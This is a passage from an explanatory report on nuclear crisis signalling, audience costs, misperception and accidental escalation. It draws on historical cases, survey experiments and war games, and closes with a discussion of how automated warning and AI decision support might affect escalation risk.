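| | Warning time | Contact channels | Mixed conventional and nuclear forces |
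|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | About 3 minutes between the capitals | None working between the two Koreas; the UN Command can reach the North's army | North Korean launchers can carry either warhead, and the South's conventional missiles threaten nuclear forces and leaders |
| Taiwan | About 3 minutes across the strait; much longer to Beijing or Washington | None official between Beijing and Taipei; American and Chinese military lines that China has suspended before | The DF-26 can carry either warhead, and American forces would have conventional reasons to attack it |
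| Russia and NATO | About 4 minutes from Kaliningrad to Warsaw; up to half an hour between Russia and the United States | Direct military and risk-reduction lines between Moscow and Washington; written messages to NATO | Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad can carry either warhead |
| India and China | Not tested in 2020, when neither side used missiles | Regular meetings of commanders and diplomats | Not involved in the 2020 fighting |

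## Do rivals understand each other's signals in a crisis?

North Korea's threat to retaliate for warning shots may be partly a bluff. South Korea learns very little when North Korea insists that it is serious, because a bluffing government would insist just as firmly. Any state in a dispute gets better terms if its rival believes it would rather fight than give way, so governments have reason to exaggerate their resolve, and their rivals have reason to discount what they say. As a result, a state that really would fight may be unable to convince its rivals before fighting begins.

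### Two ways to make a threat believable

One way to make a threat believable is to send a costly signal, an act or statement that a bluffing state would be unwilling to make. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by using up resources that can't be recovered, for example by mobilising troops. When India mobilised after the 2001 attack on its parliament, hundreds of its soldiers died, many of them in mine accidents, although no war followed. A leader can also tie hands by arranging to suffer later if the threat is not carried out. Schelling's example was the American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war.

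Suppose a state wants a disputed valley and its rival does not know how much. The valley is worth 10 points to a half-hearted government and 60 to a determined one. War is worth −15 to the half-hearted government and 10 to the determined one, and giving way is worth zero to both. The rival will yield only if it thinks it faces the determined government. To make it yield, the half-hearted government would give up at most 10 points by mobilising. The determined one would give up as many as 50, the difference between getting the valley peacefully and fighting for it. A mobilisation that lowers the state's payoff by 20 points is therefore convincing, because only the determined government would order it.

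A leader loses nothing at the time by publicly vowing to fight. Suppose breaking the vow would lose a government 20 points at home. A determined government can make it freely, because it would fight anyway, but a half-hearted government may be tempted too. Once it has made the vow, it would fight, because it would lose 20 points by backing down and only 15 by going to war. If it gains 10 points when the rival yields, and thinks there is an 80% chance of that, the vow is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or 5 points, so it will make the vow. One time in five, it ends up in a war over a valley it never thought was worth fighting for.

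The 20 points in this example are what political scientists call audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a threat and then back down. Fearon introduced the idea in 1994 and suggested that democratic leaders might suffer more because voters can remove them, which would make their threats more credible than a dictator's. As the example shows, audience costs can prevent a war by revealing which leader is serious, or cause one by making it too damaging for a leader who was bluffing to back down.

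### Do voters punish an empty threat?

It is hard to check whether the public punishes leaders who back down from threats in real crises, because a leader whose threat works never has to back down. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for such punishment in the crises since 1945 where it seemed most likely to appear. They found no clear case in which a public opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through, which would have been the strongest evidence.

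The nearest case was the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France gave it an ultimatum to let their troops occupy positions there, bombed its airfields, landed a small force and then withdrew under American financial pressure. The ultimatum was clear and the retreat was public. Only 34% of British respondents had favoured such an ultimatum beforehand, but days after the ceasefire 53% approved of Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party won a larger majority in 1959. The opposition had attacked him for using force, but hardly anybody attacked him for not carrying out his threat.

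Voters did punish President Carter over the American diplomats whom Iranian students took hostage in 1979. By mid-March 1980, a month before Carter spoke of military action as the only next step, 60% of Americans already wanted him to act more strongly. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished him for weakness and incompetence, and would have done so even if he had never made the threat.

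They accept that audience costs can arise when a hawkish public has pushed a leader into a threat. But if the leader then backs down, a penalty for inconsistency is hard to distinguish from a penalty for being soft. Their cases are therefore good evidence that leaders can abandon threats that voters disliked with little penalty, and weaker evidence about threats that voters supported. Survey experiments, which use invented crises, can separate the two penalties and find some penalty for inconsistency.

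The course notes *Audience costs* summarise a 2012 article in which Trachtenberg reviewed a dozen crises between great powers, from 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis, that all ended without war. He found that democratic leaders seldom tried to make it harder for themselves to back down, and that their opponents took little notice of such constraints. In the 1911 crisis over Morocco, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, did stir up opinion at home to strengthen his position. A British minister, David Lloyd George, replied with a public warning, but Trachtenberg thinks he was simply making it clear that Britain would fight if Germany asked for too much. Germany settled for less than its public had come to expect, and the disappointment badly hurt its government.

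### The defenders' replies

In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) points out that the German case is an example of the costs that Trachtenberg doubts. He also sees a contradiction in the critique. If leaders avoid public commitments because these would bind them, opponents ought to notice when a leader makes one, and if the commitments aren't binding, leaders have no reason to avoid them.

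The Cuban missile crisis suggests how both of Trachtenberg's claims could be true. President Kennedy had warned publicly in September 1962 against offensive missiles in Cuba, and in October he told his advisers, half joking, that he should have said he didn't care. He and his brother Robert agreed that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told Khrushchev that the missiles would cause a "political explosion" in the United States. Khrushchev went ahead, apparently expecting Kennedy to keep quiet until after the November elections. The domestic pressure on Kennedy was real, but Khrushchev ignored a Soviet expert's warning about it. Slantchev objects that this could be the general rule only if opponents were persistently dense, but leaders may miss such signals simply because they are busy and dislike the advice they get.

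Other defenders have changed the theory. Slantchev denies that democracy was ever essential to it, and Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that scholars underestimate how far dictators can generate audience costs, since they too have supporters who can turn on them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates each country's costs from its behavior in disputes, and finds that regime type, a free press and long rivalries all matter. In that model, a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because it expects to win them, but its rivals start fewer, and the net effect of higher costs everywhere would be more peace. The estimates assume that the mechanism exists, so they cannot be used to test whether it does.

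Vietnam is a hard case for both sides. Many historians argued that Kennedy's public vows to defend South Vietnam had left him unable to back out. Trachtenberg's contribution to *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) presents evidence that Kennedy did not feel bound by them. According to an aide, the day before his death Kennedy asked for a thorough review, including whether the United States should be in Vietnam at all. The political scientist Richard Betts replies that a president can plan to withdraw without having decided to accept defeat, and that voters care more about what they want now than about what a president once promised. By the mid-1970s, a president who kept Nixon's promises to South Vietnam would have suffered more politically at home than one who broke them.

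In the same forum, Jervis suspects that neither Kennedy nor Nixon knew what he would do if he had to choose between losing and escalating. Fearon's models assume that a government knows how determined it is and only has to prove it. If Jervis is right, a government may lack not only credibility but also settled intentions for its rival to discover.

Reiter argues that states prefer sinking costs to tying their hands, because money already spent cannot drag them into the wrong war. He finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, given the loopholes in these treaties. Yet *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser 2014) found that a defence pact with a nuclear power seems to deter attacks, while stationing that power's nuclear weapons on the ally's soil adds little. This is the opposite of what one would expect if only sunk costs counted, since the pact ties hands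 and the stationing sinks costs. Perhaps a pact deters because it shows that two states already have strong reasons to help each other, in which case the loopholes matter less.

### Do nuclear threats work as signals?

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change what it was doing. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about one time in five, and those from other states about one time in three. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it has but are of little use for taking something from others, because the threat to use them for that purpose is not believable.

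Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2013 study of 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with the larger arsenal got its way a little more than half the time, and the other side about one time in six. Kroenig argues that a state with more weapons can run a higher risk of nuclear war because it would suffer somewhat less in one. In the brinkmanship formula given earlier, its *D* is smaller.

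The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig counts a state as winning if it achieved its main aims, even if it only wanted to keep things as they were, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. It is easier to frighten a government out of doing something new than into publicly undoing what it has done. In the Iranian hostage crisis, where nobody threatened nuclear use, Carter's warnings not to harm the hostages or put them on trial seem to have worked, while his demands for their release did not. Kroenig's evidence is also thinner than it looks, because his 52 observations come from only 20 crises and include each pair of states twice, once from each side.

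Some nuclear signals fail because the other side does not understand them. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces and sent armed bombers on patrol near Alaska. He hoped Moscow would think him reckless enough to use nuclear weapons over Vietnam and would press North Vietnam to make peace. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode from declassified files in 2003. Senior American commanders did not know the alert's purpose, and the Soviet Union made no concession. Moscow might also have connected the alert with its border conflict with China, then at its height, and concluded that the United States was preparing to exploit a Sino-Soviet war. Reiter counts this among several failed attempts to feign madness, along with those of Mao and Khrushchev.

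### How a cautious act comes to look hostile

Theories of costly signals deal with whether the sender is sincere, while Jervis spent much of his career studying how the receiver interprets what it sees. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) draws on psychology and diplomatic history to set out the common errors that states make about one another's intentions.

The process that Jervis called the spiral model usually begins with a state that thinks of itself as defensive. It assumes that others see it the same way, so it underestimates how threatening its precautions look. When its rival responds with precautions, the state cannot explain them as fear, because it believes it has given no cause for fear. It concludes that the rival is aggressive and arms further. Each government explains its own harsh acts by its circumstances but attributes the other's to the other's character.

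Concessions may not break the spiral, because a government that is sure of its enemy's hostility can explain them away. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs, though keeping them in uniform would hardly have reassured him either.

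How a government reads a rival's signal depends heavily on how it expects an enemy to behave. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival is hostile. The rival then shows restraint, perhaps by leaving an obvious target alone. The government believes that a peaceful rival would do this 60% of the time. If it thinks that a hostile rival would do so only 10% of the time, its estimate of hostility falls to 40%. If it thinks that a hostile rival would be cunning enough to fake restraint 50% of the time, its estimate falls only to 77%. Both calculations are logical, so the misperception lies in the assumption about how often enemies pretend, which people seldom examine.

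A restrained act can even seem more threatening than doing nothing. If a government hits a few targets to avoid a larger war, a rival that expects deceit may wonder what the small strike was preparing for. In the interviews described earlier, Indian and Pakistani experts expressed both of the attitudes in Jervis's account. They believed their own side was defensive and were suspicious of the other side's offers.

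Reassurance is not always the right policy. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Jervis's 1976 book contrast the spiral model with the deterrence model, in which a government underestimates an aggressor's hostility, makes concessions and so invites an attack. The remedy for one situation makes the other worse, and a government facing an ambiguous rival does not know which situation it is in. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis also warned against blaming every conflict on misunderstanding. Even in retrospect, he found it hard to see how the West could have made Japan feel secure before 1941, and he doubted that either a harder or a softer American policy would have brought the Cold War to a peaceful end sooner.

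### What rivals meant and what their opponents understood

The 1962 war between China and India is a useful test because scholars have explained it with both theories. In the 1950s China built a road through disputed mountain territory to help it control Tibet. India discovered the road in 1958 and demanded that China withdraw. In September 1959 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published the two governments' letters, and the Indian public, which had known nothing of the dispute, was furious. Nehru reportedly said that he would no longer be prime minister if he agreed to a proposed exchange of territory. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded that the public anger Nehru had aroused then constrained him.

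Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru was acting on a hard line he had held all along when he decided at the end of 1960 to push Indian posts forward into the disputed area, since public interest had died down by then. He also expected to win if it came to a fight. Indians, including Nehru, saw the Chinese road as aggression rather than as a means of suppressing the Tibetan revolt. Mao also misread India. According to research based on transcripts of a 1959 Politburo meeting, he took criticism in the Indian press as proof that the Indian government was backing the Tibetan rebels, because he did not realize that Indian newspapers were independent of the government. China attacked in October 1962, defeated the Indian army and withdrew a month later.

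Audience costs could hardly have persuaded Mao that India's threats were credible if he did not distinguish Indian public opinion from the Indian government. To a leader who does not make that distinction, a free press makes a democracy look more hostile, whether or not it makes the democracy's threats more credible.

Other evidence from Asia supports Jervis. In the Brasstacks crisis of 1986–87, each army took the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Washington missed China's warning over Korea partly because China's premier, Zhou Enlai, gave it on 3 October 1950 to the Indian ambassador, whom American officials thought too sympathetic to Beijing. A visible build-up might have convinced them, but China moved its army into Korea in secret, to surprise them. Slantchev has modelled this problem elsewhere, arguing that a state that expects to fight may have good reason not to prove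 it, since its opponent would use the warning to prepare.

India chose to spare Pakistan's air defences on the first night of the 2025 conflict, and probably lost aircraft as a result. This was a credible signal of restraint, because a government planning a large war would have been unlikely to accept such losses. But losses signal restraint only if the rival sees them as the result of a choice, and Pakistan's air force could instead treat them as evidence of its own skill.

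### Do Indian and Pakistani audiences punish restraint?

Election results give little support to the idea that Indian voters insist on retaliation. The Congress-led government decided against air strikes after the Mumbai attack of November 2008 and won re-election six months later, with Congress rising from 145 seats to 206. Modi's party also gained seats in 2019, after the air strike near Balakot. Voters may have rewarded force in 2019 without having punished restraint in 2009, but other issues also influenced both elections, so neither result shows how much the crisis mattered.

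After India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire in 2025, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, who had announced it, received so much online abuse that he closed his social media account to the public. The anger seems to have done the government little harm. In Pakistan, a Gallup Pakistan poll of about 500 people a few days after the ceasefire found that 96% thought their country had won. Both governments had told their publics that the fighting had succeeded, so these reactions do not show how either public would treat a leader who openly backed down.

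Pakistan offers a severe example of a leader who lost power after backing down. Nawaz Sharif agreed in July 1999 to withdraw from Kargil, and the army overthrew him in October. The immediate cause was his attempt to dismiss his army chief, Musharraf, but the quarrel over who was to blame for Kargil had already badly damaged their relations. Sharif's audience resembles the kind Weeks describes, since the people in a position to punish him were generals rather than voters. An Indian government trying to judge whether a Pakistani prime minister can safely compromise would learn more from the army's mood than from opinion polls.

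Leaders can also make restraint easier by controlling what the public hears. Four days after the Galwan valley clash of 2020, Modi said that nobody had intruded into Indian territory. Opponents accused him of hiding a loss, but the statement gave India less to avenge. It also made his position harder for China to read. Audience costs are supposed to make a leader's threats credible, so a leader who reduces them gives up some of that credibility.

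### Reading the private record

Public statements made during a crisis are poor evidence of how rivals understood each other's signals, because the statements are themselves signals. Interviews and memoirs are also weak evidence, because participants know how the crisis ended and want to look wise. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis stated that there had been no deal over the American missiles in Turkey. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the book, admitted that he had removed evidence of a deal from the diaries it was based on. President Kennedy had privately promised to remove the missiles, so for many years scholars who treated the Soviet retreat as a victory for public resolve relied on a false account of what Khrushchev received.

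Archives can show what leaders said before they knew how a crisis would end. The White House tapes record Kennedy worrying about his own threat, and researchers can use Soviet and Chinese papers to check whether the intended recipient noticed a signal at all. If a government's internal discussions never mention the enemy's public opinion, audience costs are unlikely to have influenced it.

Private remarks are not always sincere. Kennedy may have told senators who opposed the Vietnam War what they wanted to hear, and governments destroy or withhold the papers that embarrass them most. The records on today's rivalries, in Islamabad, New Delhi, Beijing and Pyongyang, are mostly closed, so nobody can yet study the signals of 2025 as Sagan and Suri studied those of 1969. Even full records may not be enough. Jervis and colleagues had nearly all the important documents from July 1914 and still disagreed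 about what each government wanted, which suggests how hard it was for the governments themselves to tell.

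## How do people respond to incidents in experiments and war games?

Where archives are closed, researchers can invent a crisis and study how people respond to it. In a survey experiment, many people read a short news story, called a vignette, and the researcher changes one detail of it for one group. Because the groups are chosen at random, any difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from that detail. Causes are rarely this easy to separate in real events. American support for war jumped after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, but the attack killed Americans, humiliated the country and revealed Japan's aims at the same time.

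In a crisis war game, small teams play a government or its military staff and have from half an hour to several hours to agree on a response. Researchers can change one detail between teams here too, and they can learn what worried the players by listening to them argue. But war games produce far fewer results, because a team of five makes one decision where a survey would collect five answers.

### Dangerous flying over the East China Sea

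An attack could make people less willing to fight, because they now expect greater losses, or more willing, an effect that political scientists call provocation. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested which effect occurred among 1,761 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. All of them read that China wanted to restrict American military operations in the East China Sea. A fifth read nothing more, and the rest each read about one of four incidents.

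| Incident in the vignette | Respondents who would use force to assert American claims |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| China shoots down an American plane, killing the pilot | 64% |
| A Chinese plane makes several close passes and nearly hits an American one | 46% |
| A Chinese plane makes close passes and hits the American one, killing its pilot | 58% |
| An American plane crashes in a storm, killing the pilot | No significant change from 40% |

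The comparison between the collision and the near-collision is the most relevant to accidental war. The Chinese pilot flew the same way in both versions, and respondents did not rate China's intentions or strength differently. Only luck decided whether the planes touched, yet the collision moved about one respondent in eight towards force. With roughly 365 people in each group, the true shift probably lies between 5 and 19 percentage points. The collision also made people more willing to accept economic losses. Their tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war rose too, but by too little to rule out chance.

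The storm had no such effect, so respondents were not simply unwilling to let a death be wasted. Dafoe and colleagues explain provocation by reputation and honour. A country that backs down after an adversary harms it may gain a reputation that invites more challenges, and its people may also feel, as a matter of honour, that they owe the dead some response. When respondents ranked their reasons, avoiding a costly war came first. The attack and the collision made them care more about punishing China and honouring the pilot, but the evidence on reputation was weaker.

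The brinkmanship formula given earlier can express this idea. It counted yielding as zero. If a death makes yielding cost *H*, the highest risk of disaster worth running rises to

(*qV* + *H*) / ((1 − *q*)*D*).

With the earlier figures (*q* = 0.5, *V* = 1, *D* = 100), that limit was 1%. If the government would lose as much by backing down after a death as the disputed prize is worth, *H* is 1 and the limit rises to 3%. The government will then run three times the risk for the same prize.

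Decades of research on public opinion have found that casualties reduce support for wars. This is compatible with the experiment's finding, since one pilot's death adds little to the expected cost of a war but a lot to the anger. Nobody has established at what point the cost begins to outweigh the anger. The experiment also left out the simplest kind of accident, in which the other side does harm without behaving aggressively, as India did when its missile landed in Pakistan in 2022. It also had no group that read that China had apologised. Dafoe and colleagues think apologies calm such crises, and point to the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, in which Russian warships fired on British fishing boats, and the Hainan collision of 2001. These historical examples cannot separate the effect of the apology from that of the governments' wish for peace.

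### Respondents in China, Pakistan and India

The results do not seem to be limited to Americans. Dafoe and colleagues got similar results in several smaller, earlier studies, one of them in China. Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui (2021), in *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia*, surveyed 1,823 people in the Pakistani province of Punjab and found more support for escalating than for de-escalating after a provocation by an adversary. The leader in their scenario had made no earlier threat, so the pressure to escalate was separate from audience costs.

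In a study of 2,513 people in India, Charaniya (2025) found that telling some of them about a territorial dispute the country had settled peacefully modestly raised support for settling with any of its neighbours, though the effect varied between people. Charaniya argues that violence has the opposite effect because it raises fears about defending the homeland. If so, each clash would make the public less willing to compromise in the next one.

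These studies found results in the same direction as the American one, but their scenarios differ too much to show whether Pakistanis or Indians are easier to provoke. One difference may come from beliefs about allies. In the Stimson Center's national survey *Confidence and Nationalism in Modi’s India*, most Indian respondents expected American military support in a war with China or Pakistan. People who expect help have less reason to fear escalation.

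### Would people believe that it was an accident?

In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington blamed faulty maps, but many people in China thought the bombing was deliberate. Chu, Holmes and Traven begin *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* (2020) with this case and argue that people are more likely to call an act intentional when its results are morally bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe had found this pattern in 2003, using a story about a company whose policy either harmed or helped the environment.

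The *Inferring Intentions from Consequences Online Appendix* describes an experiment in which respondents read about Alex, an American officer in Iraq who orders an attack on an insurgent weapons facility. In some versions the attack will also kill civilians or destroy a heritage site, and in others it will save them. Alex knows this and does not care either way. 79% of respondents thought Alex had caused the bad results intentionally, while only 36% thought so of the good ones. The sample had 783 people, and a separate group of 328 university students gave similar answers.

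The study is weaker evidence about accidents than the opening example suggests. Alex foresaw the deaths and went ahead, so respondents had some reason to hold him responsible for them. The American planners in 1999 said they did not know that the building was an embassy. Many Chinese people also found it hard to believe that such a well-equipped air force could make that mistake, a judgment about American competence that does not depend on any bias. The study did not test an accident, though it makes it plausible that victims will tend to see intention in one.

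According to the appendix, a state that punishes an accident may provoke retaliation from a rival that thinks the punishment undeserved. Suppose each side answers the other's last blow with probability *r*. An accident then leads on average to *r*/(1 − *r*) further blows, so raising *r* from 60% to 80% increases the average from 1.5 to four.

### Denying the obvious

A government that fears retaliation may deny what it did, even when the evidence is plain. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* gives the results of three experiments on such denials, published in the journal *International Organization* in 2024. American respondents read that foreign warships had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Half read that the accused government claimed responsibility, and half read that it denied any involvement. The researchers combined support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes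 and war into a score from 0 to 100.

| Accused state | Evidence in the vignette | Respondents | Change in the score after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Independent observers thought the ships looked Iranian | 954 | −14 |
| Qatar | Independent observers thought the ships looked Qatari | 477 | −20 |
| Iran | Witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and news reports | 492 | −3, which could be chance |

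Denial worked partly by creating doubt about who was responsible. By the appendix's more cautious method, doubt explains about a fifth of the effect for Iran and nearly half for Qatar, whose denial was presumably easier to believe. Respondents who read a denial also worried less that inaction would damage America's reputation, and in the first two experiments they felt less insulted. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between the effects of a Russian denial and an admission. The third row of the table suggests that denial has less effect when the evidence is stronger, although even then it made respondents somewhat less sure of Iran's guilt.

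The experiments surveyed only the public of the victim country. In May 2025, Pakistan denied its drone launches despite strong evidence, as in the third experiment. The denial also made India's reply look unprovoked to many Pakistanis. A false denial may therefore anger the denying country's own public even if it calms the victim's.

The experiments also leave open what a government should do after a real accident. The vignettes compared denial with a claim of responsibility that expressed no regret, which is quite unlike India's admission of its 2022 misfire. An Indian denial would have given Pakistan's officers, who had tracked the missile, less reason to believe that nobody had ordered the launch, even though it might have soothed Pakistani newspaper readers.

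### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Survey respondents answer alone, whereas officials argue with colleagues first. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, therefore ran games for 28 people with military experience, in seven teams. Each team acted as the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board.

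None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes, while all three teams with a crewed aircraft did. Seven games is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly the three with a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. They joked about the loss, and one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The mood was different in the teams that had lost a crew, and two of them sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even there, most of the discussion was about preventing another attack rather than about anger. Both kinds of team worried about looking weak, but the drone teams still held back, so that worry alone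 cannot explain the strikes.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American military officers, who also wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. Russia's responses to Turkey in 2015 fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian bomber the next month. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth about $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

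Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes the book's claim that they "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Whether this makes war less likely overall depends on the size of each effect. If drones doubled the number of incidents, each would have to be less than half as likely to escalate for the total risk to fall. Another of Lin-Greenberg's games suggests that commanders are also more willing to shoot drones down, which would add to the incidents. In May 2025 India and Pakistan went from drones to missile attacks on air bases within about two days, so the extra steps do not always prevent escalation.

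### Threats to nuclear command

Lin-Greenberg's games stopped well short of nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a much larger series of games with 580 players in 115 teams. They held the games online and at universities, military colleges and laboratories in several countries, and about 71% of the players were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a border region after stirring up a revolt there. In a second scenario, which some groups did not play, the neighbour invaded and readied its nuclear weapons.

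The researchers gave some teams a secret cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Some teams learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A quarter of the teams were in both groups and a quarter were in neither.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All teams: put nuclear forces on alert | 33% | 81% |
| All teams: used nuclear weapons | 0% | 9% |
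| Teams with a cyber weapon and no weakness of their own: used nuclear weapons | 0% | 21% |
| Teams with a cyber weapon and a weakness: used nuclear weapons | 0% | 11% |
| Teams without a cyber weapon: used nuclear weapons | 0% | 0% |

These teams did not rush to strike before losing control of their nuclear weapons, although many theorists expect a government that fears for its nuclear command to do so. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, often because they doubted that their own would work. This supports the doubts of Kroenig and Massa.

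But some of the threatened teams protected themselves by giving launch authority to junior commanders or automatic systems. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system, even if the attack hit nothing else. Under that order, a technician who mistook a software fault for sabotage could start a nuclear war that no government had chosen.

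Players made dangerous choices more out of confidence than out of fear. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92% of those with both the weapon and the weakness. More than 30% of the teams without the weapon still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that planned in writing to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Posen feared that conventional war would lead to attacks on nuclear forces as a by-product, but these players chose them, believing that a hidden cyberattack was one of the less provocative options.

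The nuclear results rest on very few decisions, since 9% of the teams is ten at most. If fifty teams without a cyber weapon played the second scenario and none used nuclear weapons, the method applied earlier to India and Pakistan rules out only a risk above about 6%. Schneider and colleagues made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that if it did not affect the players, a weaker one would be unlikely to. They recommend building command networks with many separate routes, which would make an attacker less sure of success. But *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later theoretical paper, argues that while highly centralised networks can tempt a state into deliberate escalation, complex and entangled ones raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

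### From players to leaders

The choice of method can affect the results. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with an online war game, both testing whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular effects make escalation more likely. They did in the survey, but the trend was weaker in the game. Comparisons within one study are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute figures. A collision probably does provoke real publics more than a near-collision, but the share of Americans who would favour force after a collision could differ from 58%.

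Real shootdowns also suggest that the games overstate how often a government will use force in reply. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but ordered no strike. Kennedy had also held back after the loss of the U-2 over Cuba. In Lin-Greenberg's games, all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft would have struck. A dead crew does seem to matter more than a lost drone, as it did in the games.

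One reason may be that the players were acting as military planners, and several of Kennedy's military advisers also wanted to strike. The games may be a better guide to the advice a president will hear than to how the president will respond to it. Groups can also restrain their leaders. One of Schneider's players, who had argued for using nuclear weapons, reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

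Survey respondents are further from the decision to go to war. Dafoe and colleagues think public anger could push leaders towards war after a collision, which is a reasonable worry for a government that has promised to answer every attack. The Hainan collision was almost exactly their scenario with the nationalities reversed. Many Chinese people were furious, but Beijing still settled for a letter of regret. Public anger probably had more effect on what China needed to end the crisis than on whether it would fight.

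Neither series of games had a live opponent. Teams wrote a plan and nobody responded to it, so the results show how people make an opening move but cannot show a spiral of the kind Jervis described. The players also faced no real consequences. Lin-Greenberg notes that this may make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis. It could also make them more cautious than a real leader. Kim Jong Un, for example, would be deciding whether to use nuclear weapons while believing that the other side was trying to kill him, a threat the players did not face.

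## Do automated warning and AI advice make accidental escalation more likely?

Military staffs now consult software as well as one another. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to put artificial intelligence (AI) into conventional weapons and nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp (2026) give a calmer account of the United States in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They say that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon, which mainly wants AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and has used it to support operations in Iran.

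Kimball worries that faster warfare will leave commanders less time to think, and that they will choose from options drawn up by software. People under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. If Kimball is right, software could push leaders into war, as A.J.P. Taylor thought railway timetables did in 1914. Kimball also fears that autonomous weapons might hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and cites India's 2025 attack on Pakistan as a precedent. But the danger of the strike on Nur Khan air base came from how Pakistan might interpret it, and that danger would have been the same whether a person or a program had picked the target.

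### Does software give leaders more time or less?

A missile's flight time is fixed, so faster analysis of a warning should leave leaders more time for judgement. If officers need ten minutes to check a signal and software needs two, leaders gain eight minutes. But an enemy's software can shorten that time, because an enemy that can find mobile launchers quickly can also destroy them quickly. A government might also use the eight minutes to launch sooner instead of checking the warning again.

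Scharre and Depp have argued since 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. AI is already being used to defend command networks against cyberattack. Software might quickly show technicians whether an intruder's code was meant for spying or sabotage. It might also have compared the satellite report that Petrov doubted in 1983 with other evidence. But the same tool can be reassuring or threatening. Software that could identify which Chinese DF-26 launchers carried nuclear warheads would help American planners avoid them, or destroy them first.

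More accurate warning can make a mistaken launch more likely. In the earlier wartime example, the system gave a false alarm one night in a thousand, and an alarm meant a 91% chance of a real attack. If software cut false alarms to one night in ten thousand, an alarm would mean a 99% chance. For a government willing to launch when 90% sure, the risk of launching on a false alarm during a hundred-night war would fall from about 10% to 1%. But a government that insisted on being 95% sure would never have acted on the old system's alarms and would now act on all of them, so its risk would rise from zero to 1%. Automation bias would make this worse, because leaders might act as if the system were better than it is.

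### How AI could feed a misunderstanding

Johnson considers what AI might add to each of Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation. A state may want AI to help find enemy submarines and mobile missiles for its own protection, but the enemy will fear losing its ability to retaliate. That fear depends on whether the enemy believes the technology works. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they rely on outdated figures. Armed forces that depend on digital networks also become more vulnerable as they become more capable, which gives both sides a reason to strike first.

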